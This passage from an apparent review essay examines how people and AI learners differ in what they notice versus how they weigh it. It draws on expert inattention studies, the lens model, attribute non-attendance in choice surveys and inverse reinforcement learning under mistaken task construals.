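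Fingerprint analysts are a better example. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, gave 40 analysts and 40 novices six pairs of prints and asked whether each pair matched. In the last pair, one print contained an image of a gorilla. For half of the participants, the gorilla was small and near the edge, and analysts and novices spotted it about equally often (six of 20 and four of 20). For the others, it covered nearly the whole print and looked like thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices saw this large gorilla, but only two of 20 analysts did, although the analysts looked for about twice as long and were much better at matching prints.

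A finger leaves thicker ridges when it presses harder, and analysts learn to disregard this thickening. Robson and Tangen therefore interpret the result as a sign of skill. But the evidence is fragile. The difference was statistically significant only when they counted people who first mentioned the gorilla in answer to a follow-up question. The analysts were also about twenty years older than the novices, and people may miss more as they age, though age alone should also have affected how often they noticed the small gorilla.

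In both experiments the gorilla was irrelevant to the task. It is more worrying when people miss something that matters for a goal they all share. In one experiment in Ekelund and colleagues' review, 40 hospital nurses managed a simulated patient who was going into shock. Of the 19 nurses with less than two years on a ward, 16 noticed the diagnostic signs that the experimenters had planted, compared with only 10 of the 21 more experienced nurses. The nurses shared a profession and an aim, but they had noticed different signs when they decided what to do.

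In other experiments, experts noticed more than novices. Of 75 experienced police officers who carried out a simulated traffic stop, 50 noticed a pistol on the dashboard, compared with 42 of 100 trainees. But experience evidently doesn't make people notice more in general. Across the 14 groups that Ekelund and colleagues reviewed, with 1,153 people, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the item was relevant to the experts' field made no clear difference either.

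### The lens model

These studies all record whether someone noticed something. The psychologist Egon Brunswik instead compared people's judgements with the truth. In his lens model, a person uses cues to infer something they can't observe directly. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from cues such as the number of floors and the size of nearby buildings.

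Researchers collect many such judgements and fit two regressions, which find the weights that best predict a quantity from a set of cues X₁ to Xₖ. One predicts the judge's estimates, Yₛ, and the other predicts the true values, Yₑ, from the same cues:

Yₛ = Σⱼ βₛⱼ Xⱼ + εₛ

Yₑ = Σⱼ βₑⱼ Xⱼ + εₑ

The β's are the weights, and the ε's are whatever the cues fail to predict. If the tourist relies heavily on nearby buildings, that cue has a large βₛ. If nearby buildings reveal little about a skyscraper's true height, its βₑ is small. The lens model equation then breaks down how accurate the judge is:

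rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined the results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found these averages:

| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ (achievement) | Correlation between the judge's estimates and the true values | 0.55 |
| G (matching) | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.81 |
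| Rₑ (predictability) | How well the cues predict the true values | 0.79 |
| Rₛ (consistency) | How well the cues predict the judge's estimates | 0.80 |
| C | Correlation between the two sets of errors | 0.05 |

When C is zero, achievement is the product of G, Rₛ and Rₑ. The equation therefore separates a judge who uses the wrong weights (low G) from one who applies good weights erratically (low Rₛ), and both from one who faces outcomes that are hard for anyone to predict (low Rₑ). On average, a formula that applied the judges' own weights consistently would have reached an accuracy of 0.64, compared with the judges' 0.55.

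G was also lower in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in tasks with two or three (0.88). This may be because people can't attend to so many cues at once, or because they find it harder to learn the right weight for each.

### What a regression weight leaves out

The β's depend on how often a judge notices each cue as well as how much importance the judge attaches to it, so they are not pure preference weights. Suppose Ana and Ben are doctors who rate how much danger their patients are in, and some of the patients are breathing fast. Ana always notices and adds three points to the rating. Ben thinks fast breathing is twice as serious and adds six points, but he notices it only half the time. On average, each of them rates fast-breathing patients three points higher than the others, so the regression gives both doctors a weight of 3.

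If a judge notices a cue in a random share q of cases and gives it a weight of w each time, the cue's regression weight will be q · w. This is the simple model's product of noticing and weighing, averaged over many cases.

Ben's lapses lower his consistency, Rₛ. If nothing else affects the ratings, Rₛ is 1 for Ana and about 0.58 for Ben. If fast breathing correlates with true danger at 0.8, Ana's accuracy is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.46. But a third doctor who always noticed the breathing and used the rating scale carelessly could have the same figures as Ben, and a reminder to check the patient's breathing would help only Ben. With several cues, a judge who misses some more often than others will also have a lower G, as if the judge had misjudged how important those cues were.

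Scholten and colleagues make the related criticism that a regression assumes a judge applies the same weights every time, although people use different cues on different occasions. It also leaves out the order in which people look for cues and when they stop. Someone might check the most informative cue first and, if it favours one option, decide without considering the rest. A regression over many such decisions could give every cue a weight, even if the person never weighed two cues against each other. In most experiments people seem to combine several cues, but more of them stop early when looking up each cue has a cost.

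Scholten and colleagues propose a model that also uses response times. In the model, people become more sensitive to how informative the cues are as they practice. Early on, they tend to rely on the most conspicuous cues, much as the physics novices relied on disks and inclined planes.

Many lens model studies can't test what judges notice, because the experimenter gives them a list of cues and their values. In studies where judges had to find the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 where they were given a list. A positive C means that the regressions' errors in predicting the judgments and the outcomes tend to go in the same direction. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that the judges who found their own cues were using information the researchers had left out of the regressions. An AI developer who fits weights to a fixed list of features could likewise miss what an expert notices.

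### Equal goals and unequal knowledge

The clearest evidence for treating construal and preference weights as separate targets would come from two people who care about the same things and know the same things but still notice different things. The chess recall result comes close to ruling out goals as the explanation, because the beginner could not have placed 16 pieces however much they wanted to remember them. But the players had very unequal knowledge. The physics students shared a goal and largely agreed on which words mattered, but they had different concepts. With fire officers, we can't even assume the weights are the same, since years of fighting fires could change how much an officer is willing to risk to save a building.

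The random boards count against explaining expertise by knowledge of facts and rules alone, because the master knew as much about chess when looking at a random board as when looking at a real one. A store of patterns helped the master, taking effect within five seconds and determining what the master could take in. That is good evidence that people with the same goal can construe the same scene differently, but it does not separate construal from knowledge. It also suggests that an assistant without an expert's patterns would need to learn them, because a reminder or a stronger preference would not supply them.

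The nurses' results are better evidence of a difference in noticing alone. The experienced nurses presumably understood the signs of shock at least as well as the junior nurses, and there is no obvious reason to think they cared less about the patient. The same review includes an experiment in which 28 of 46 medical students, but only 10 of 31 qualified anaesthesiologists, noticed problems such as a patient's head moving during a simulated operation. Both experiments were small, and a few of the 14 comparisons could favour novices by chance. However, Ekelund and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies.

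The fingerprint analysts certainly knew what a gorilla looks like, but ignoring it didn't hurt their performance, so a planner that keeps only what serves its goal would have ignored it too. Robson and Tangen came close to running a cueing test when they asked participants, "Did you notice anything unusual in the final trial?", but by then the prints had disappeared from the screen. If the analysts had been able to look again and had found the gorilla, that would have been stronger evidence that they had missed it only because of their attention.

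## Whether behaviour can show which part differs

The fingerprint analysts' answers alone could not show why they had missed the gorilla. Developers are often in a similar position because they have only a record of what a person or system chose. Even an unlimited amount of such data might not show whether salience or weight explains the choices, which is a problem of identification.

### One number with several causes

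Suppose a developer has an assistant rate thousands of possible replies to suppliers, some of which expose a customer's data. Let q be the share of these exposures that the assistant notices, and w the weight it gives to an exposure when it notices one. As with Ana and Ben, the two doctors who rated their patients' danger, a regression on the ratings can recover only the product q · w.

Suppose the coefficient for exposure is estimated at −1.2. The assistant may have a weight of −6 and notice exposure a fifth of the time, a weight of −2.4 and notice it half the time, or a weight of −1.2 and notice it every time. A million more ratings would make the estimate more precise without favouring any of these explanations. Yet an assistant that notices exposure a fifth of the time needs to notice it five times as often, while one that always notices it needs a weight five times as large.

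The spread of the ratings contains more information than their average. In the customer-file example, both assistants' ratings of the full file average 4.8, but the forgetful assistant rates it at 6 four times in five and at 0 otherwise, while the assistant that always notices rates it at 4.8 every time. However, an assistant that always noticed could produce the same scattered ratings if its concern for privacy varied from one time to the next. Salience may also be a matter of degree, as Hyland and colleagues propose. An assistant could then give exposure a fifth of its full force every time, and its ratings would not vary.

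Another clue is how the assistant responds to larger breaches. If it overlooks exposure four times in five, it will send in full at least 80% of the files that it should redact, however many customers they expose. If it always notices exposure but has a weight of only −1.2 per customer, the full file is worth 6 − 1.2n when it exposes n customers. The redacted file is worth 1, so the assistant redacts every file that exposes five or more customers. This clue is only reliable if large breaches are as easy to overlook as small ones, which is unlikely because a thousand home addresses are harder to miss than one.

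### What a cue can separate

The two parts come apart in a context where the assistant is certain to notice the exposure. There q equals 1, so the coefficient is the weight itself, and the developer can work out how often the assistant notices in ordinary use:

q = ordinary coefficient / coefficient when noticing is certain

If a cue changes the coefficient on exposure from −1.2 to −6, the assistant had been detecting exposure a fifth of the time. If the coefficient stays at −1.2, the assistant had been detecting exposure all along but gave it little weight.

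This calculation assumes that the cue works every time and that it changes neither the assistant's weight nor its beliefs. If the assistant assigns probability p to the file containing personal data, the coefficient is q · p · w, and a change from −1.2 to −6 has at least three possible causes.

| What the cue changed | q · p · w before the cue | q · p · w after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.2 × 1 × (−6) | 1 × 1 × (−6) |
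| Belief | 1 × 0.2 × (−6) | 1 × 1 × (−6) |
| Weight | 1 × 1 × (−1.2) | 1 × 1 × (−6) |

A cue can easily change both beliefs and weights. An assistant that reads "Consider whether this file contains other people's data" may infer that the file does, because otherwise nobody would ask. Sher and McKenzie found that people make this kind of inference from a speaker's choice of words. The assistant may also conclude that its user wants more privacy, and give exposure more weight from then on.

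An experimenter could check for both problems. She could detect a change in belief by adding the same cue to files that plainly contain no personal data. An assistant that had only been overlooking exposure would look, find nothing and send the file, but one that took the cue as evidence of exposure might hold some of these files back. She could detect a change in weight by adding the cue to files with a title such as "Customers' home addresses", where the assistant would notice the exposure anyway. If it rates those files lower with the cue than without it, the cue has done more than draw its attention to the exposure.

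Economists have tried a similar cue on people in a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* (Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which 960 farm households in Ethiopia chose between livestock markets with different fees and facilities, such as a watering trough or a veterinary clinic. Each household made 12 choices. After the sixth, the interviewer said that some earlier respondents had not paid attention to all the services, and added, "We expect respondents to consider all the services". More households then seemed to take every feature into account. The amount they were willing to pay changed significantly for two of the eight facilities, and fell slightly for most of them.

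It may seem odd that people who pay more attention would offer less money. But analysts calculate willingness to pay by dividing a facility's coefficient by the coefficient for cost, and each of those is a product of noticing and weight:

willingness to pay = (q_facility · w_facility) / (q_cost · w_cost), ignoring the minus sign on cost

A household that starts to notice the fee more often will seem to value every facility less, even if its weights haven't changed.

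Kassie and colleagues say their reminder did not imply that people had to consider everything. But many people would take "we expect" to imply that, so some households may have changed their answers to please the interviewer. Everyone also heard the reminder at the same point, so practice or boredom could explain some of the difference.

### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

The problem also arises outside weighted sums. In Dietrich and List's theory, different combinations of a salience function and a preference ranking can produce the same choices. If the theory can explain an agent's choices, it can also explain them by treating every property as salient in every context and attributing the choices to the ranking alone. On that explanation, William always notices politeness and has a fixed preference for big fruit near chocolate. The two explanations may still predict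 different choices in a new situation, such as a dinner where the host mentions manners as she passes the chocolate.

Dietrich and List suggest three kinds of criteria for choosing between such explanations. Under a difference-making criterion, a modeller counts a property as salient only if it makes an observable difference to the agent's choices, and she derives the ranking systematically from those choices. This prevents her from inventing motives. But exposure makes no difference to the choices of the indifferent assistant, which sees the customers' names and sends them anyway. The modeller would therefore describe that assistant as not considering exposure, and so couldn't distinguish it from an assistant that really doesn't consider exposure, as a developer wants to do.

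A modeller can also prefer the most parsimonious explanation, with few salient properties, little change between contexts, and a ranking that covers as few bundles as possible. These aims can conflict, because an agent that considers only two properties at a time may have to consider different ones in different contexts. Parsimony would favour the assistant with a constant weight of −1.2 over the one with a weight of −6 that it applies only occasionally. A developer who followed this criterion would try to strengthen the assistant's weight, even if the real fault was that the assistant often overlooked the relevant property.

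The remaining criterion is evidence other than choices, such as what people say or how their brains respond to a property. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know which properties they are considering better than they know why they are considering them. If so, asking William would help establish what was salient at the dinner with chocolate, but would help less in predicting when he will next fail to consider politeness. Of the three criteria, only this one adds new facts, so only this one could show a developer that the simpler explanation is wrong.

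### Revealed attention

An observer who sees only a person's choices can still learn something about their preferences by assuming something about how attention works. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that without such an assumption any preference fits any choices, because the person may have ignored every option except the one they picked. Their theory covers overlooked options, not overlooked features. For example, a shopper has a fixed ranking of products, considers only some of those on sale, and buys the one she ranks highest among them.

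Their assumption is that removing an option the shopper wasn't considering doesn't change which other options she considers. If S is the set of available options and Γ(S) is the set she considers, then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Masatlioglu and colleagues call a rule with this property an attention filter. Someone who considers only the first page of search results, or only the three cheapest suppliers, has one. The assumption could fail on a crowded shelf, where products a shopper ignores may still hide others from view.

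Under this assumption, inconsistent choices are informative. Suppose an assistant can reply to a supplier with a redacted file, the full file or a short summary, and chooses as follows.

| Available replies | Choice |
|---|---|
| Redacted file, full file, summary | Redacted file |
| Redacted file, full file | Redacted file |
| Full file, summary | Full file |
| Redacted file, summary | Summary |

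When the full file, the redacted file and the summary are all available, the assistant picks the redacted file. When the full file is removed, it picks the summary. No single ranking fits both choices if the assistant always considers every available reply. If it had not been considering the full file, removing that file would have changed nothing. So it must have considered the full file and preferred the redacted one.

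The choices do not show where the summary ranks. The assistant may like the summary best but overlook it whenever the full file is available. Or it may like the summary least, and choose it over the redacted file only because it doesn't think of redacting unless the full file is offered. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that both explanations fit this pattern, so they draw only the conclusions that hold under every possible explanation.

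An observer who assumes full attention can get a preference backwards. In another of their examples, a shopper only walks down the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. The shop always puts y and z there when it has them. A third product, x, comes in a box too big to share an aisle with y. So the shopper never buys x when y is on sale, and she buys y when those are the only two products in the shop, which makes her seem to prefer y. But when all the products are in stock she buys z, and when y sells out she switches to x. When z sells out as well, a fourth product moves into the first aisle and she switches to that. The first switch shows that she prefers z to y, and the second shows that she prefers x to z, so she must prefer x to y.

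We can't learn anything from this method about people whose choices are consistent. If one ranking fits all of a person's choices, she may have compared all the options each time, or she may have considered only the one she picked. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the theory to data from an experiment and could not recover a single preference for 63% of participants. When they also assumed that people consider at least two options before choosing, they recovered at least five of the 45 possible comparisons for every participant. The average was nine, about a third of what they could have recovered by assuming full attention. With the added assumption, the theory still fitted more than 99% of the participants whose choices had fitted the original version.

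An assistant that sends the full file every time is perfectly consistent, so its choices would reveal nothing. If we assume that it compares at least two replies, we can infer that it prefers the full file to something else, but not whether it thought about the customers while comparing them. For features, the nearest equivalent to removing an option is deleting a feature from the situation. If the assistant behaves differently once the column of home addresses is deleted, it had been taking the addresses into account, but if it behaves the same, it may have missed them or it may not have cared.

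### Doctors who said they ignored the cost

Choice modellers study feature non-attendance by asking people which features they ignored, or by estimating this from people's choices with a latent-class model. The model assumes that the population contains hidden groups, some of which give certain features no weight.

Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013), in *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, did both with 571 Norwegian doctors, about a quarter of those invited. The doctors read about a 50-year-old patient with a newly diagnosed chronic condition and made 12 choices between two medicines for her. The medicines differed in effectiveness, total cost, cost to the patient, whether the patient preferred them, and how much good experience the doctor had with them. Afterwards, the doctors said which of these features, if any, they had chosen to ignore.

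The statistical model assumes that each doctor considers some subset of the five features. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible subsets, from none of the features to all of them. For each subset C, the model uses the same kind of formula as a reward model to work out how likely each choice would be if only those features counted. The probability of a doctor's 12 choices is then

P(choices) = Σ_C P(C) · Π_t P(choice t | C)

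where Π_t means multiplying over the 12 choices. Hole and colleagues estimated one version in which everyone who considers a feature gives it the same weight, and another in which the weights vary from doctor to doctor.

| Feature | Doctors who said they ignored it | Estimated share ignoring it, same weights | Estimated share ignoring it, varying weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 23% | 37% | 8% |
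| Effectiveness | 9% | 22% | 8% |
| Cost to the patient | 25% | under 1% | 0% |
| Patient's preference | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| Doctor's experience | 26% | 27% | 3% |

Once the weights could vary between doctors, most of the apparent non-attendance to total cost and to the doctor's experience disappeared. Many doctors who had seemed to ignore these features had probably just given them less weight than their colleagues did. The model with varying weights also fitted the choices better, but a fifth of the doctors still appeared to have ignored the patient's preference.

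However, the division between ignoring a feature and caring little about it depends on how the researchers assume weights vary. Hole and colleagues used a log-normal distribution, which allows weights very close to zero but never exactly zero. A doctor who noticed the total cost but did not care about it at all could therefore be grouped only with those who ignored it. They acknowledge that when a feature has no weight, their model cannot estimate how many people considered it. They also assume that each doctor considers the same features in all 12 choices, so the model has no separate category for a doctor who forgot about cost in some of them.

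The doctors' own reports were informative but unreliable. When Hole and colleagues added them to the version with varying weights, doctors who said they had ignored total cost had an estimated 50% chance of having done so, compared with 3% for the others. For the patient's preference, the figures were 79% and 13%. A quarter of the doctors said they had ignored the cost to the patient, but hardly any of them chose as if they had. Hole and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have wanted to signal that patients' costs were not their main concern.

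Allowing for non-attendance made little difference to most of the estimated tradeoffs. The largest difference was in the extra total cost the doctors would accept to give the patient the medicine she preferred. This was about 36,000 kroner a year in the simplest model and 56,000 in the model allowing for both non-attendance and varying weights. Hole and colleagues suspect that doctors ignore less than most survey respondents do because doctors make similar choices at work.

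### Saying, looking and using

Other groups also respond to features they say they ignored. In *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, Hess (2014) asked 916 British rail travellers to choose between journeys that differed in fare, travel time, ticket flexibility, and whether they included a reserved seat and free wifi. Those who said they had ignored wifi were still willing to pay about £1.00 for it, compared with £5.02 among the others. For a reserved seat, the figures were £1.11 and £5.67.

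The travellers who said they ignored wifi valued it about a fifth as much as the other travellers did. This is the same ratio as between −1.2 and −6 in the assistant's case, and it is just as ambiguous. Perhaps a fifth of those who said they ignored wifi valued it as much as anyone and the others did ignore it, or perhaps all of them gave it a small weight. Hess thinks both kinds of traveller may be present.

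Hess then gave the travellers six more choices without the features they had said they ignored, and found no systematic change in how they valued the remaining features. This is reassuring for survey designers, but it can't show whether the travellers had really ignored those features, because removing a feature from a weighted sum leaves the other weights unchanged even for someone who had been considering it.

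*Joint use of attribute importance rankings and non-attendance data in choice experiments* (Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe, 2016) reports the same mismatch among people in Lebanon who chose between shawarma sandwiches with different safety certificates. People who said they had ignored several features could still rank all of them by importance. Chalak and colleagues cite eye-tracking research as further evidence that people consider the features they claim to ignore. In that research, people looked at a feature for about as long whether or not they later said they had ignored it.

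However, according to the review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, people can rest their eyes on a feature without noticing it because their attention is elsewhere. Eye tracking is therefore better at ruling out attention than at proving it. If someone never looked at a price on the screen, they cannot have used it, but looking at it for two seconds doesn't show that they did.

The same review reports that people use up to 20% more of the information about features when their choices have real consequences. This complicates another way of telling the agents apart, which is to add a penalty for exposing customers. The penalty should change the choices of an indifferent assistant, but it might also make one that hadn't noticed the problem look more carefully. If an agent improves when the stakes rise, that doesn't prove it had noticed the problem and not cared.

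### What a zero weight can mean

Most researchers who run choice experiments still assume that people consider every feature. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, reviewed 70 choice-experiment articles published from 2021 to 2025 in six leading environmental economics journals. About three quarters did not mention non-attendance, which means ignoring one or more features, and only two made it a main part of the analysis. Yet non-attendance seems common. They cite a review of 32 earlier studies in which, on average, only 47% of people considered every feature and 30% ignored the cost.

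Hindsley and colleagues also reanalysed two surveys with a simple two-group model, in which one group weighs every feature and the other weighs none. In a survey of 906 people about restoring an estuary in Florida, the model put 24% of people in the zero-weight group, and allowing for that group lowered estimated willingness to pay by 15% to 20%. In a survey of 485 people about charter fishing trips, the model put 45% in that group. Allowing for them raised estimated willingness to pay for higher catch limits by 14% to 27% for most kinds of fish but lowered it by 26% for king mackerel. An analyst who ignores non-attendance therefore can't assume the error will be in a particular direction.

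In the model, a person who gives no weight to any feature chooses at random. This describes both someone who clicked through the survey to finish it and someone who failed to notice the details, so the 45% does not measure the share of anglers who overlooked something.

A zero weight on cost alone has another possible explanation. Hindsley and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Whitehead, Howard and Cornicelli, which estimated that 14% of people ignored only the cost of a policy, 31% ignored only how much it would achieve, and 11% ignored both. Whitehead and colleagues argue that ignoring the cost can be a sign of hypothetical bias, the tendency to answer differently when you won't really have to pay. Someone with this bias may read the price and care about money as much as anyone, but give the price no weight because she treats the question as a chance to express support for the policy.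 An analyst who has only her answers could easily conclude that money doesn't matter to her.

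## Learning rewards from people who see the task differently

Choice modellers usually want to estimate what people would pay for something. AI developers use people's behaviour to build a reward function that a system will act on, so if they misjudge what someone noticed, that mistake can become part of the system's goals.

### The usual assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. This has an advantage over copying the behaviour, because a reward function also applies in new situations. A robot that has watched someone leave the spinach on her plate at home can predict that she won't order it in a restaurant.

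Rane and colleagues set out the standard method as an application of Bayes's rule. If ζ is the sequence of states and actions the learner has observed, then

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(R) is how plausible the reward function R was beforehand. P(ζ | R) is how likely someone with that reward would be to act this way, which the learner finds by multiplying together, for every step, the probability that a good planner would take the action the person took.

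To work out what a good planner would do, the learner needs the transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The standard method uses the true T and assumes that the person planned with it too. This allows for random mistakes, but not for mistakes she makes because she failed to notice something, such as a door.

This assumption matters a great deal because even a very mild mismatch between people's real behaviour and a learner's model of it can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) report this result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

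### Alice and the bakery

In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice wants a coffee. She strongly prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise she can get in that way, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. A learner that assumes she planned with a correct map infers that she prefers fast food.

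The solution they propose is to infer the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Here T̃ is the transition function Alice planned with. Rane and colleagues call this the inverse construal problem because it inverts the theory of value-guided construal, inferring from behaviour how a person construed the task.

To illustrate the difference with a small calculation, suppose a learner watches Alice in three neighbourhoods, each with a bakery and a fast food restaurant. In one neighbourhood the bakery is on the street, and she goes to it. In the other two it is in a courtyard, and she gets fast food. When both places seem reachable to her, she goes to her preferred one 95% of the time. The learner initially considers the four combinations in the table equally likely.

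| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of these three trips | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 90.7% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 4.3% |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 | 4.8% |

The joint learner assigns a 91% probability to Alice preferring the bakery. The standard learner assigns 5%, because it considers only the two rows in which she knows about the buildings. Its estimate would get worse with more data of the same kind, falling below one in a trillion after 30 trips in the same proportions.

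The joint learner gets Alice's preference right because its data include a trip with the bakery on the street. With only the two courtyard trips, it would have put the chance that Alice prefers the bakery at about 35%, so it would still have leaned the wrong way, though less confidently than the standard learner. The street bakery serves as a good cue because Alice is certain to notice that she can get in.

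### Mazes with hidden shortcuts

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in grid mazes containing large blue blocks. A walker could pass through the light blue squares in a block, called notches, but not through the dark blue ones. Some simulated walkers knew how to use the notches, and others treated every block as solid. Each walker also preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one.

In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard learner inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner got the preference right. When the walkers understood notches, the two learners did about equally well. But the joint learner had an easy task, because the researchers had given it the two possible construals. They acknowledge that a real setting has countless more features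 and that such a simple model would not be enough.

They also showed the paths to 100 people and asked them whether each walker had realised the notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink.

| Walker | People who got the preference right |
|---|---|
| Understood notches, preferred pink | 99% |
| Understood notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Did not understand notches, preferred pink | 70% |
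| Did not understand notches, preferred yellow | 98% |

In the hardest case, most people corrected for what the walker had missed. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the standard learner's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also helped by telling participants beforehand that the notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal could seem inaccessible for this reason. The study is good evidence that people can reason about someone else's construal once they know what it might leave out, but weaker evidence that they would think to do so on their own.

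It isn't clear whether Alice is misinformed or just hasn't noticed that the buildings are unlocked. Rane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that she could cut through them if only she "knew" they were unlocked, but used "noticed" in the version they published in 2024. Both cases produce the same T̃, so the equations don't distinguish them, but a reminder to check the doors would be enough only if she hadn't noticed.

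T̃ also describes only how the world responds to actions. A person may overlook something she cares about when she judges outcomes, such as a neighbour's flower bed on her shortcut, and a learner would have to account for that separately.

### How much the bound tells us

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals. Let v be the total reward that a learner's policy earns in the true task. Then

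|v(joint) − v(standard)| ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay, and |R|max is the size of the largest reward available at any step. The last term, the mismatch, is the sum of the differences between the true probabilities and the ones the person imagines, for the state and action about which she is most wrong.

Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards range from −1 to 1, and the mismatch is 0.2, as it would be for a person who thought that an action that always works fails one time in ten. The bound then allows a gap of 0.9 ÷ 0.01 × 0.2 = 18. But every policy earns between −10 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the gap can never be larger than 20. Once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22, the bound excludes no possible gap. Alice is certain that she can't walk through a building that is in fact open, which is a mismatch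 of 2, so the bound allows a gap of 180.

The bound comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They also calculate the actual gap in a small example, where it equals the mismatch times γ/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, the gap is 1.8, a tenth of the bound. Viano and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but this example does not reach it. Their problem is also slightly different, because their expert acts in a different environment from the learner's, as when a driver demonstrates in another car, while Alice walks through the real city with the wrong map in her head.

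Serious harm is therefore possible under the bound, but not necessarily likely. The maze simulations are better evidence that ignoring construals misleads a learner, but only in mazes designed to have the problem.

### When a wrong reward fits badly

A learner could check how well its best explanation fits the observed behavior, and a poor fit might indicate that the learner has left something out. In the table of Alice's trips, the best explanation available to the standard learner gives the trips a probability of under 5%, while the true explanation gives them 95%.

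*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* reports a test of this kind with a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice, on which the car had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers tried to explain 100 of the driver's trips using inverse reinforcement learning. Their model could include a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how random and how far-sighted the driver was. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. A more flexible reward function might have done better, but in this case a bonus for driving on ice did not accurately reproduce the behavior of a driver who tended to ignore it.

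The researchers could also estimate what simulated drivers tended to ignore when they already knew the drivers' rewards. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect than a tendency to ignore traffic cones. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver who tends to ignore parked cars has good reason to attend to them, so the tendency has less effect on the driver's behavior.

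Some economic models estimate both parts together by assuming that information takes effort to acquire and that people acquire only as much as is worth the effort. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer can then use a person's choices to recover both their reward and how much effort information takes them. As with the attention filter, the estimates are only as accurate as the assumed model of attention.

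### Two switches

A mistaken understanding of the task can also cause problems when people write down a reward function instead of demonstrating the task. In an example from *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a supervisor wants a robot to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe state, but she is wrong about which one does. Any reward function she would accept as correct favours the switch she believes is safe, and so sends the robot to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works under both her understanding of the task and the robot's.

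This conclusion depends on attaching rewards to actions. The robot can't act once it reaches an end state, so in their example it can earn a reward only for pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would work under both pictures of the task. Viano and colleagues attach rewards to states for much the same reason, since an action's value depends on what it leads to. A learner that aims to recover which outcomes someone wants, instead of which actions she wants taken, is less affected by her mistakes about how the world works.

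### Robots that lack the person's features

The learner watching Alice had a better representation of the task than she did, but robots often have a worse one than the people who teach them. Bobu and colleagues argue that robotics researchers shouldn't expect a robot's representation to match a person's by default, because nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter to a person.

Suppose a robot can carry a mug one metre in a straight line over a laptop, or a metre and a half around it, and its owner always prefers the longer route. The robot represents the length of the route and the tilt of the mug, but not the laptop. The tilt is the same on both routes, so the robot can explain her choices only by concluding that she likes long routes. It will then take detours even in rooms without a laptop. The missing feature causes the wrong weight on length, and more comparisons of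 the same kind would only make the robot more confident in that weight.

Bobu and colleagues propose to measure how well a robot's representation is aligned with a person's by

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

where o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of the same situations. F is a linear map, so the first part measures how closely weighted sums of the robot's features can reproduce the person's. The second part subtracts a penalty, λ, for every dimension in the robot's representation. A robot that records only length and tilt does badly on the first part, because no combination of those two reveals how far the mug is from the laptop. A robot that works from every pixel of its camera image has the information somewhere, but it pays for thousands of irrelevant dimensions, any of which might happen to correlate with its owner's choices.

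After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that a more structured representation is usually better aligned but takes people more effort to provide. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that a person's demonstrations can reflect uneven attention to different features, in which case the demonstrations may not supply all the structure.

The measure treats the person's representation as the target, which is not always what she would want. A guide robot that matched Alice's representation exactly would also miss the unlocked building. A robot would serve her better if it understood her representation well enough to interpret her choices, but used a more accurate one to find the bakery.

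### The peanuts the shopper never saw

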